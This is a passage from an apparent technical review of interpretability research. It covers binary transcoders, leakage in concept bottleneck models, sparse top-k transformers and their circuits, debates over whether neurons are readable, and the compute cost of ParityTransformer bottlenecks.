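The binary version also did better on sparse probing in most layers. The table gives accuracy for the smaller model. The fine-tuned transcoders had extra training to preserve the language model's output probabilities.

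| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Quirke and colleagues' table shows binary transcoders ahead in three of the four layers both before and after fine-tuning, although they describe them as behind before fine-tuning and ahead afterwards. The binary transcoders' lead is clearer in layers 9 and 27 than in layer 18, and they are behind in layer 0.

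### Is polysemanticity impossible to remove?

Quirke and colleagues suggest that binarisation pushed the information in faint activations into the features that fire constantly. They suspect that polysemanticity can be moved but not removed, though they say they cannot prove it. If they are right, a network's activations cannot be completely broken down into readable parts.

The experiments don't establish that the information moved, and the result for the larger model fits that idea poorly, since the binary features kept their lead after weighting. One could test the idea by checking whether the frequent binary features can be predicted from the faint activations of the continuous version.

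The training method is another possible cause. Besides the binary autoencoders that collapsed under Adam, some other runs had many dead units. The approximate gradient may also have contributed, since reconstruction improved with the Gumbel-softmax method. Quirke and colleagues also acknowledge that binary units may need a wider dictionary than they were able to train.

Some frequent features may not be polysemantic. Suppose a model tracks how far through a document it is, as a number from 0 to 1. Binary units could represent this number in binary, with one unit per digit, so the first unit would be on throughout the second half of the document. That unit would fire on half of all tokens and look meaningless in short passages, yet it would have one precise meaning. Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing binary and continuous features because some concepts are matters of degree.

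Binary units fitted to these two models after training did not give a readable account of everything in their activations. A model trained with binary units from the start might organise its information differently, so this finding may not apply to it.

### Concept leakage

Graded scores cause a similar problem in concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts and then use them to predict an answer. Most of these models are soft, meaning they pass on a probability for each concept, while hard models pass on only yes or no. A soft model's probabilities can carry information about the answer that the concept labels don't contain, which researchers call concept leakage.

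*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, but the model could give a cat 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and a dog 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail. The final layer then only has to check which score is higher to tell them apart. Both scores correctly describe the animal, but a person reading them would see no basis for the answer.

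Leakage can occur even if the concept scores are trained independently of the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used pictures of handwritten digits with all the fours and fives removed. They first trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", which were false for every picture. A second network then used the two probabilities to predict whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, although the true concept labels would have allowed only 50%. The probabilities depend on how much a picture looks like a four or a five, and this resemblance differs between odd and even digits.

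Training the concepts and the answer together directly rewards leakage. Havasi and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. In the first column of figures, a picture counts only if the model got all 112 concepts right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, normal weight on concept accuracy | 47.7% | 75.4% |
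| Soft, a tenth of that weight | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, a hundredth of that weight | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The 0.1% figure is less bad than it looks, because 112 independent concepts that were each right 94% of the time would all be right together in only about 0.1% of pictures. Still, the hard model did far better by the same measure. Interventions gave clearer evidence that the soft scores carried extra information. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true ones, the hard models got better at naming the species, but the jointly trained soft models soon got worse because each correction erased the extra information in a score.

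Using hard concepts need not reduce accuracy much. In Park (2026), *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, ordinary hard models were between 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points less accurate than soft ones on three image datasets. Park also modelled which concepts tend to occur together, such as a black crown and a black throat, so that correcting one concept updates the others. This hard model was more accurate than the soft one on all three datasets, with 72.4% against 67.5% on the bird dataset.

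### Combinations of units

Hard concepts can't carry extra information in graded values, but several of them together can still carry it. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 combinations, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own, and CUB has 112 concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, using meaningless concepts that each indicated which side of a random boundary a picture fell on. With one such concept, a network could tell odd from even 55.8% of the time. With 100, it was right 78.3% of the time using hard concepts and 92.4% using soft ones.

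Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the usual bird labels encourage combinations of concepts that identify the species. Researchers normally give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, even when only the head is visible. These labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model can therefore recognise the species first, fill in that species' standard concepts, and then use them to identify the species again.

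Saralajew and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone, using both the raw scores and the scores rounded to yes or no. The concept embedding model in the table shows the user one score per concept but passes a longer vector for each concept to its final layer.

| Model | Labels | Model's own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
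| Concept bottleneck | One list per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | One list per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | Separate for each photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | Separate for each photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

Rounding the scores made almost no difference with one list per species, so hard concepts would not have removed the information. Rounding removed more with separate labels. For comparison, the best classifier trained on the human annotations of each photograph reached only 37.5%, though Saralajew and colleagues do not treat this figure as a strict ceiling because the annotations are noisy.

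Much of the extra information came from parts of the picture unrelated to the concept. When Saralajew and colleagues computed each score from a patch only 33 pixels wide, the accuracy of predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, models trained with one list per species often scored wings and tails based on the head.

Codes in a codebook can also carry meaning in combination. With k = 1, codes from the same codebook cannot combine at a single token, but codes from codebooks in different heads or layers can.

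### Codes at neighbouring tokens

In a transformer, information can also be spread over several tokens. In the phrase "not happy", one code might mark the negation and another happiness. An attention head at a later token can combine both codes to represent that the speaker is unhappy, although neither code has that meaning alone.

A codebook limits how much information each token can carry, but later attention heads can combine information from several tokens. One choice from 10,000 codes carries at most 13.3 bits, so ten tokens can together carry up to 133 bits. A code can also fire on a word near the one it describes. Tamkin and colleagues found a code for fighting that fired on "the" beside "quarrel". Deleting the codes at "quarrel" might leave the information about fighting intact, so an intervention at a single token can fail even when the researcher has labelled the code correctly.

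### Connections that skip the bottleneck

Finally, information can pass around the bottleneck. The concept embedding model trained with separate labels was 15 points more accurate than a classifier could be using only its visible scores. A classifier given the hidden vectors reached 68.6%, which accounts for the whole difference. In the version trained with one list per species, blurring the body part that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

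Some designers deliberately add a bypass, usually called a side channel, because the list of concepts is incomplete. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe an extreme case in which a single extra neuron carries the answer, so the final layer can ignore every concept. To detect this, they replace the side channel with a signal that doesn't depend on the input and count how often the prediction stays the same. They report that models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on their side channels, and that penalising changes in the prediction caused by this replacement reduces the reliance.

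Leakage tests that examine only the concepts can miss information that passes around them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by checking whether predicted concepts reveal more about the answer than the true concepts do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies a related measure to four types of model. One type had a leakage score of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

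*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful when important concepts are missing. One of the paper's bird classifiers had only 22 labelled concepts, plus 500 unlabelled units. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to avoid leakage, and predicted the concepts about equally well. Training also penalized wrong answers when all 22 concepts were set to their true values, which taught the final layer to use the concepts. Correcting concepts then improved the answers. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for a species.

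This is a good reply to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but the 500 unlabelled units are still unreadable. The 26-point difference in accuracy suggests how much they can contribute. Having unreadable units may be acceptable to someone who wants to correct a classifier, but it is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know everything that led to an answer.

Bypasses are also common in language-model interpretability. Most of Quirke and colleagues' transcoders were skip-transcoders, which add a linear function of the block's input to the output of the sparse units. The linear part is continuous, never switches off and isn't listed among the active features, so making the sparse units binary restricts only part of the transcoder's output.

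In Tamkin and colleagues' codebook transformers, the residual stream passes around every codebook. If the stream contains (0.9, 0.2) and a block adds the code (0, 1), the next layer receives (0.9, 1.2), and the 0.9 never went through that codebook. This matters less when every attention head and MLP block has a codebook, as in the finite-state model, because the stream then consists of the original token's vector plus codes from earlier blocks. The tokens and the full list of codes therefore determine everything that later layers receive. This is not true of the larger language model they interpreted, because its MLP blocks have no codebooks. Information can also hide in or pass around the parity bottlenecks of Mack and colleagues, because they keep graded scores and cover only the inputs to MLP blocks.

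A discrete bottleneck limits how much information can cross one point in the network at one token, and training cannot get around this limit. But a full record of the computation would require a bottleneck on every path, and a person would still have to work out what the codes mean in combination and across tokens. If some paths remain open, a researcher can hold the bottleneck's output fixed while changing the input. If the answer still changes, it depends on something the list of codes does not contain.

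## Does letting only a few neurons fire make each of them interpretable?

Softmax linear units shrank weak activations, but later layers could still use them. The Sparse Transformer, which Korznikov and colleagues released in October 2026, removes them by setting all but the k strongest activations in each MLP block to zero.

Letting only a few neurons fire should push each one to specialise. Suppose one neuron fires for both dragons and soup. It adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases, so part of what it adds is wrong each time, and with k = 8 only seven others can fire to correct the error. If the block has thousands of neurons to spare, training can avoid the error by giving dragons and soup separate neurons.

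### Trading width for sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, each with five layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The models differ only in the width of their MLP blocks and in k. A block of width M has M × 256 neurons, where M is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. For each width, k is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. All the models used the same random seed and were trained on the same 4.9 billion tokens in the same order. To limit dead neurons, the researchers gave new random weights to any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million.

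Width and sparsity affected the loss almost independently of each other, and a simple formula fits the results well (R² = 0.944):

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × k^(−0.015)

For M = 32 and k = 8, the model the researchers went on to study, this gives 1.696 × 0.877 × 0.969 = 1.44. The measured loss was 1.466.

The formula also gives the width needed to make up for a smaller k. Going from k = 64 to k = 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or 1.032. M has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3, to cancel this increase. A block with 2,048 neurons and k = 64 should therefore predict about as well as one with 4,700 neurons and k = 8.

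That factor is only a rough estimate. Combining the ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents gives values from 1.9 to 3.0. At M = 32, the formula predicts that the loss rises by only 0.044 between k = 64 and k = 8, while its error for the main model is 0.025. The comparison also starts from a model that is already sparse. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per block and no limit on k reached the same loss as the main model, which has 8,192 per block, so matching that loss at the main model's sparsity took eight times as many neurons.

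The formula may not hold outside the range tested. It has no lower limit, so it predicts that the loss approaches zero as blocks get wider, but real text always leaves some uncertainty about the next word. Very wide blocks also have more dead neurons. At M = 64, 15.7% were dead with k = 16 and 22.9% with k = 8, compared with 3.5% in the main model. Finally, every model had the same depth, residual stream and amount of training, and the training text was very simple.

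Korznikov and colleagues are more optimistic. They point to mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP block into many parts called experts and send each token to only a few of them. These models are often 8 to 64 times wider than ordinary ones without a proportional increase in computation. That makes wide blocks practical, but it doesn't show that the exponents stay the same in a larger model.

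### How readable the neurons are

The researchers chose M = 32 and k = 8 because it was the sparsest setting with few dead neurons. To compute AutoInterp scores for 100 randomly chosen neurons, they had GPT-4o-mini describe each neuron and then judge 20 new passages, half of which activated that neuron.

| Model | Neurons per block | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
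| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, k = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The comparison at equal width is the most informative because the two models differ only in the top-k rule. Adding the rule raised the score by 0.20, while making a dense model 32 times wider raised it by 0.10.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The average neuron in the sparse model fires on only one token in 1,024, so a test balanced between firing and non-firing passages may score broad descriptions too highly. Korznikov and colleagues also sampled the firing passages in proportion to activation strength, so the test rarely covers weak activations, which are often the ones that don't fit the description. They did not report a score for an untrained model with the same top-k rule.

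They also examined 20 random neurons by hand, four from each layer, and found a recognisable theme in each. One neuron fires on planning verbs, one on loud noises, and one on the lesson a character learns at the end of a story. Others are more specific. One responds to "listen" in phrases such as "did not listen", and another to the colon or dash just before a surprising object, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird".

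However, this last neuron also fires at about a tenth of its peak strength on "that" in "One day she heard that" and on "It" in "It was foolish", where no object appears. These weak activations have about a tenth of the peak activation's effect on the residual stream, so the label still describes most of what the neuron does. But even with top-k selection, weak activations fit the label loosely, as researchers also see in ordinary neurons.

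### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

A circuit is a group of units that together produce a particular behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the neurons that make the model continue "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", to which it gives a probability of 98.3%. They ranked neurons by how much switching each one off changed this probability, then searched for a small set that passed two tests:

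- Faithfulness is the probability of "eat" when every MLP neuron outside the circuit is off, divided by the normal probability. It should be close to 1.
- Completeness is the probability when only the circuit's own neurons are off, divided by the normal probability. It should be close to 0.

A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.956 and a completeness of 0.198. The model gave "eat" a probability of about 94% with only those neurons on, and about 19% with only those neurons off. Switching off 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

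The circuit is easy to follow. In the first layer, some neurons fire on the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers represent a named character and hunger. Neurons in the last three layers promote verbs, and then the word "eat" specifically.

To test the hunger neuron, the researchers set it to −5 times its normal activation. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of "spin", "point" and "wonder" rose. This supports the label, but the ReLU never produces a negative activation, so the test put the neuron in a state it could not normally reach.

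They repeated the search for 15 more prompts, which gives 16 in all. Within a limit of 50 neurons, 15 of the 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median size of 12. These are some of the results, measured at the smallest size that reached 0.95:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| "cry" | 15 | 0.009 |
| "better" | 10 | 0.044 |
| "eat" | 11 | 0.198 |
| "treasure" | 12 | 0.606 |
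| "mirror" | 3 | 0.905 |
| "door" | 49 | 0.016 |
| "paper" | more than 50 | – |

The "mirror" result shows why both tests matter. Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but with those three switched off, the model still gives "mirror" 90% of its normal probability. Other neurons must support the same prediction, and a diagram of the three would omit those others. Of the 15 circuits that reproduced the prediction, only nine also cut the probability to a fifth or less when switched off.

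The circuits contain only MLP neurons, so a diagram of 11 or 12 neurons leaves out the attention heads, which move information between words and kept running in every test. The prompts were also easy for the model, which gave each expected word a probability of at least 80%.

Korznikov and colleagues also didn't extract circuits from their dense models, so they don't show that sparsity made the circuits smaller. Ordinary models can have fairly small circuits too. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a standard language model made its verbs agree with their subjects. That is more than 12, but their circuit covers a grammatical rule across many sentences, while each of the TinyStories circuits explains one word in one sentence.

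### A known answer for testing other tools

Korznikov and colleagues built the model mainly as a reference for testing interpretability methods. In the comparison described earlier, the average cosine similarity to the true output vectors was 0.709 (an angle of about 45 degrees) for the transcoder and 0.465 (about 62 degrees) for the SAE.

This block was well suited to the SAE, which assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list. That assumption is exactly true here. The SAE reconstructed the output well, with an error of 3.8% of the variation, compared with 1% for the transcoder.

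The SAE probably matched the true neurons less well because it receives only the finished sum, and different sets of vectors can produce nearly the same sums. The transcoder has to predict the output from the block's input, so its units must also switch on under the right conditions, which rules out many of the wrong sets. Its advantage doesn't seem to come simply from having the same structure as the block, because it stayed well ahead when the researchers gave both methods the wrong k or a different selection rule. With k = 4, for example, the transcoder's similarity was 0.661 and the SAE's was 0.378.

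Even the transcoder recovered the neurons only partly. The directions that activate its units had an average similarity of 0.564 to the true ones, so it captured a neuron's output better than what makes it fire. The averages may also be slightly too high, because one learned direction can count as the closest match for several neurons.

### Squeezing the sparse block into a dense one

Under the superposition hypothesis, an ordinary MLP block is a compressed version of a much wider sparse one. To test what compression does, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to copy the outputs of the middle sparse block, which has 8,192 neurons. The dense block failed to reproduce 7.8% of the variation in those outputs.

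They then matched the two sets of neurons. For each sparse neuron, they averaged the activation of every dense neuron over the tokens where the sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons made up 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. The two figures roughly agree, since 8,192 sparse neurons with 20 links each make 163,840 links, or 160 for each of the 1,024 dense neurons.

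One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with nothing obvious in common. The sparse neurons fired on the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and promoted body parts, verbs, the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

The figure of 150 probably overstates how many separate meanings a dense neuron has. Eight sparse neurons fire at every token, and the count attributes the dense neurons' activity at that token to all eight. Many of the 150 may also have related meanings. The weights give more direct evidence of mixing. The researchers averaged the sparse neurons' weight vectors, with those more strongly linked to a dense neuron counting more. The average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 to that dense neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 when the links were shuffled.

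The experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons. It doesn't show whether ordinary training does the same, because the dense block was trained to reproduce the output of 8,192 existing neurons rather than to predict text. A block trained on text from the start can learn which distinctions to keep.

### The case that ordinary neurons are already readable

Cammarata argues that smaller networks drop fine distinctions instead of mixing unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of the image model InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had a neuron for each kind.

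In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The network had no more neurons than before, so this result is evidence against the view that superposition is an unavoidable response to a shortage of neurons.

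The evidence on language models is less complete. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better models, better tools and the definition of a single job may all have contributed to the change. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which Cammarata counts as related.

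Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Substituting activations predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching a neuron off. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results apply best to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, which have most of the effect on later layers.

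In Part 1 of their study, Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, not only what makes it fire. To check their interpretations, they switched neurons off or moved the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

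Part 2 uses such neurons to detect harmful text and steer models. Shone and Dunlap picked the neurons by reading their descriptions and outputs, without training anything new. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods.

These findings seem to conflict with the AutoInterp score of 0.605 for the dense TinyStories model. This may be partly because AutoInterp describes a neuron only by the text that activates it. The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel writer has an automated description that doesn't mention John, so it would probably score badly even though its effect is clear. The TinyStories study also used a fairly weak model to write the descriptions, while Tigges and colleagues used agents that could run experiments. The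 dense score may therefore reflect the test as much as the neurons. Korznikov and colleagues have published all 35 models, so other researchers could apply the newer methods to the dense and sparse versions and see how much of the gap remains.

### Replies to the case for neurons

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since researchers could know the main function of most neurons without knowing how the billions of connections between them produce an answer.

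The choice of text matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that a major reason to interpret models is to explain and anticipate their behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on typical text may fail in those situations. This concern is even stronger for the Sparse Transformer, because its neurons have labels only for children's stories.

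inneratom-ai questions how sparse ordinary neurons are. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but they left alone a shared expert that every token passes through. Including it raises the share to about 18%, or 12% if all the neurons compete in one ranking. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model can also look selective because the model has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, sorting the tokens with k-means instead made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

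### Is a bottleneck still necessary?

If Cammarata is right, most neurons can have a meaning without a bottleneck, but the number of neurons is still a problem. In the Sparse Transformer, exactly 40 neurons are active at each token, eight in each of five layers. By inneratom-ai's measure, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. Those models do far more than write children's stories, and nobody knows how many neurons a sparse model of similar ability would need. But the Sparse Transformer's count is exact, because its other neurons contribute nothing. Leaving out the weaker neurons of an ordinary model raises its loss by 2.9%, and the explanation misses whatever they contributed.

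However, ordinary neurons can be read in the models people already use, while a bottleneck requires training a different model. The ordinary model may be good enough for finding the neurons behind a particular behaviour, but a bottleneck is more useful for getting a complete list of what an MLP block did.

Neither approach deals with the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects trained transformers to compress features in the stream but not in their MLP neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The Sparse Transformer's stream is particularly crowded, with 40,960 neurons writing to 256 dimensions, or 160 per dimension.

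This crowding makes the connections between neurons hard to read even when each neuron has a clear meaning. The direct effect of one neuron on another in a later layer depends on the dot product between the vector the first writes and the vector the second responds to. A 256-dimensional space cannot hold 8,192 mutually perpendicular directions, so most pairs of neurons have some connection, whether or not it serves a purpose. Two of the sparse MLP blocks have 67 million such pairs between them.

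Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point out that two features can be strongly connected even though they never interact on real text. For example, a neuron for loud noises might seem to drive a neuron for moral lessons, although no story activates both. To find out which connections matter, anyone interpreting the Sparse Transformer still has to run it on text and switch neurons off, as Korznikov and colleagues did for their 16 prompts.

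## What does it cost to build wide sparse bottlenecks into a language model?

Each MLP block of the Sparse Transformer computes all 8,192 activations to find its eight strongest neurons. This takes little compute when the residual stream has only 256 dimensions, but the work grows with the number of features times the width of the stream. In a model of more typical size, the bottlenecks can easily use more compute than the rest of the network.

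### Storing, loading and scoring a dictionary

In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, giving every layer a flat bottleneck with 32,768 features would add 3.2 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model had before. A flat bottleneck compares its input with every feature, and each feature needs one vector that determines when it fires and another that it adds to the output. That makes 2 × 32,768 × 2,048, or 134 million, parameters per layer.

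Wide sparse bottlenecks also take more arithmetic. Scoring 32,768 features takes 67 million multiplications per token in each layer, or 1.6 billion over 24 layers, while the rest of the model needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. A small k doesn't reduce the scoring work, because the layer has to score every feature to select the k strongest.

Mack and colleagues compared wide sparse bottlenecks with their own design, the ParityTransformer, on four H200 graphics processors. The middle columns show how many times longer training took per token than for an ordinary dense model. "Levels" refers to the ParityTransformer's feature hierarchy, and a third level adds 131,072 features.

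| Model | ParityTransformer | Flat top-k layers | Parameters with flat layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205M, two levels | 1.47 | 4.62 | 1.0 billion |
| 205M, three levels | 2.06 | 16.4 | 3.4 billion |
| 1.3B, two levels | 1.22 | 3.15 | 4.5 billion |
| 1.3B, three levels | 1.55 | out of memory | 14.2 billion |

The last flat model might have run if they had split it across the processors, which they did not try.

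A mixture-of-experts design can avoid most of the scoring by sorting the features into groups and searching only the promising groups. However, a graphics processor must fetch a feature's vector from main memory before using it, and fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic. The delay matters little if hundreds of tokens in a batch need the same vector, but many of the features that interest people inspecting the model are rare and may fire once per batch or not at all.

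### Computing a feature from its number

The ParityTransformer calculates each feature's vector from the feature's index when needed, instead of fetching it. With eight features in four dimensions, for example, the indices run from 0 to 7, so each has three binary digits. The first three coordinates of the vector depend on the first, second and third digits respectively, and the fourth depends on the first two digits together. A coordinate is −0.5 if the digits it depends on contain an odd number of ones, and 0.5 otherwise.

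| Feature | Binary index | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| 5 | 101 | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| 6 | 110 | (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The first two digits of feature 6 are both 1, an even number of ones, so its last coordinate is positive. Features 3 and 5 are perpendicular, since their dot product is −0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0. Features 5 and 6 have a dot product of −0.5. No two of the eight features have a dot product above 0.5 in absolute value, although four dimensions allow only four mutually perpendicular directions.

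In the real model, every coordinate is ±1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The dot product of two features is therefore the number of coordinates where their signs agree, minus the number where they differ, divided by d. To keep it small, the signs must agree in about half the coordinates. Random choices of digits would usually achieve this, but Mack and colleagues wanted a guarantee. At the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.6, they took a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes, in which agreements and disagreements never differ by more than 2√d + 1. The dot product of any two features is then at most

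(2√d + 1)/d = 2/√d + 1/d

This is 65/1,024, or about 0.06, with 1,024 dimensions and about 0.04 with 2,048. The construction provides up to d² directions, which is over a million for d = 1,024.

For 2,048 dimensions, the rule that assigns digits to coordinates takes 2,048 × 22 bits, or less than 6 kilobytes. Storing a list of 32,768 vectors of that length at 16 bits per number would take 134 megabytes. According to the model card *cayley-large-2L-mlp_in-20B*, the bottlenecks of the 1.3B model have only about 0.9 million learned parameters, all of them biases.

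The guarantee covers pairs of features, but 48 features are active at once. If all 48 had the same strength, reading one off with a dot product in 2,048 dimensions would typically pick up an error of about 0.15 times that strength from the other 47. The features are therefore still in superposition, although their directions are close to independent.

### Searching down a hierarchy

The first d features are the coordinates of the input vector, so scoring them takes no multiplication. In the two-level version, the bottleneck keeps the 16 coordinates that are largest in absolute value. Each of these is a parent with 256 children among the 32,768 calculated features. The bottleneck scores those 16 × 256 = 4,096 children, an eighth of the large dictionary, and keeps the best 32.

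Flipping certain binary digits of a parent's index gives its children's indices, and the same 256 flips apply to every parent. In the toy example, flipping the last two digits of 101 gives 110, so feature 6 could be a child of feature 5. This flip, written 011, has the sign pattern (+, −, −, −), and multiplying feature 5 by that pattern coordinate by coordinate gives feature 6. A processor can therefore multiply the input by the parent's signs and compare the result with 256 fixed patterns in one matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast.

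Mack and colleagues choose the flips at random, so this hierarchy need not be a hierarchy of concepts. The parent of a "pig" feature need not mean "animal", for example, although training could give some of the links a meaning. A child can also be inactive because none of its parents were in the top 16, even if it would have matched the input well. Its label therefore has to describe both what the feature matches and when the search reaches it.

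In early experiments, as many as 90% of the features died. Standardising the scores eliminated dead features. For each feature, the program keeps a running mean and standard deviation of its scores, subtracts the mean from each new score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one feature usually scores 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another usually scores 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they now score 2.2 and 0.5, the first ranks higher on raw scores. Their standardised scores are 0.4 and 4, so the second now ranks higher because its score is far above its usual level. This method doesn't force all features to fire equally often, which would have been a poor fit for rare concepts.

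The bottleneck sits in front of every MLP block. Mack and colleagues also tried it in front of the attention blocks and got a similar loss, but the features there were harder to interpret.

### The price of training

The ParityTransformer needs somewhat more time per token and many more tokens than a dense model of the same size to reach about the same loss, and its total overhead is the product of the two. Mack and colleagues trained their models on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. Dense models reached about the same loss after 3 billion tokens at 1.3B parameters and 2.13 billion tokens at 205M.

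| Model | Tokens | Time per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, two levels | 6.7 × | 1.22 × | 8.2 × |
| 205M, two levels | 9.4 × | 1.47 × | 13.8 × |
| 205M, three levels | 9.4 × | 2.06 × | 19.4 × |

A model with these bottlenecks costs about 8 times as much as a dense model at 1.3B parameters and 14 times as much at 205M. The three-level version of the 205M model costs about 19 times as much, which is outside the paper's stated range of 8 to 14 times. The paper gives that range for "the 1.3B parameter scale", but the 14 comes from the 205M model.

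Henry, one of the paper's co-authors, has also published dense models trained on the full 20 billion tokens, with measurements by the coding agent Claude Code. In *vanilla-large-20B*, the dense 1.3B model reached a lower loss than the ParityTransformer after 5.4 billion tokens, a ratio of only 3.7. For the smaller size, the ratio in *vanilla-small-20B* is 7.6 with two levels and 6.3 with three.

The 6.7 is a better estimate of how much more training is needed in practice than the lower figure at 1.3B, because it compares two finished models. Training usually ends with a phase in which the learning rate falls and the loss improves quickly. The ParityTransformer and the dense model that trained on 3 billion tokens had both finished this phase, but the 20-billion-token run was still at its peak learning rate when it passed the target. An earlier pair, described in *vanilla-24L2048-parity-cold*,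 needed 20 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, a ratio of 5.3.

The overhead is smaller for the larger model in both sets of measurements. That is encouraging, but two model sizes are too few to predict the overhead at 100 billion parameters.

The new dense models also allow a comparison with the ParityTransformer on the same training data. After 20 billion tokens, the dense 1.3B model had a loss of 2.542 and the 1.3B ParityTransformer had a loss of 2.796. The difference of 0.254 nats means that the ParityTransformer's perplexity, a measure of how many next tokens a model is effectively choosing between, was 29% higher. The dense model with about 200 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, came close to the ParityTransformer, with a loss of 2.853 on the same test text after the same number of training tokens.

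This matters for running costs, which Mack and colleagues did not measure, because a developer pays for the extra training tokens once but for the larger network every time someone uses it. In training, the small dense model processed nearly seven times as many tokens per second as the large ParityTransformer.

### Are the native features better than fitted ones?

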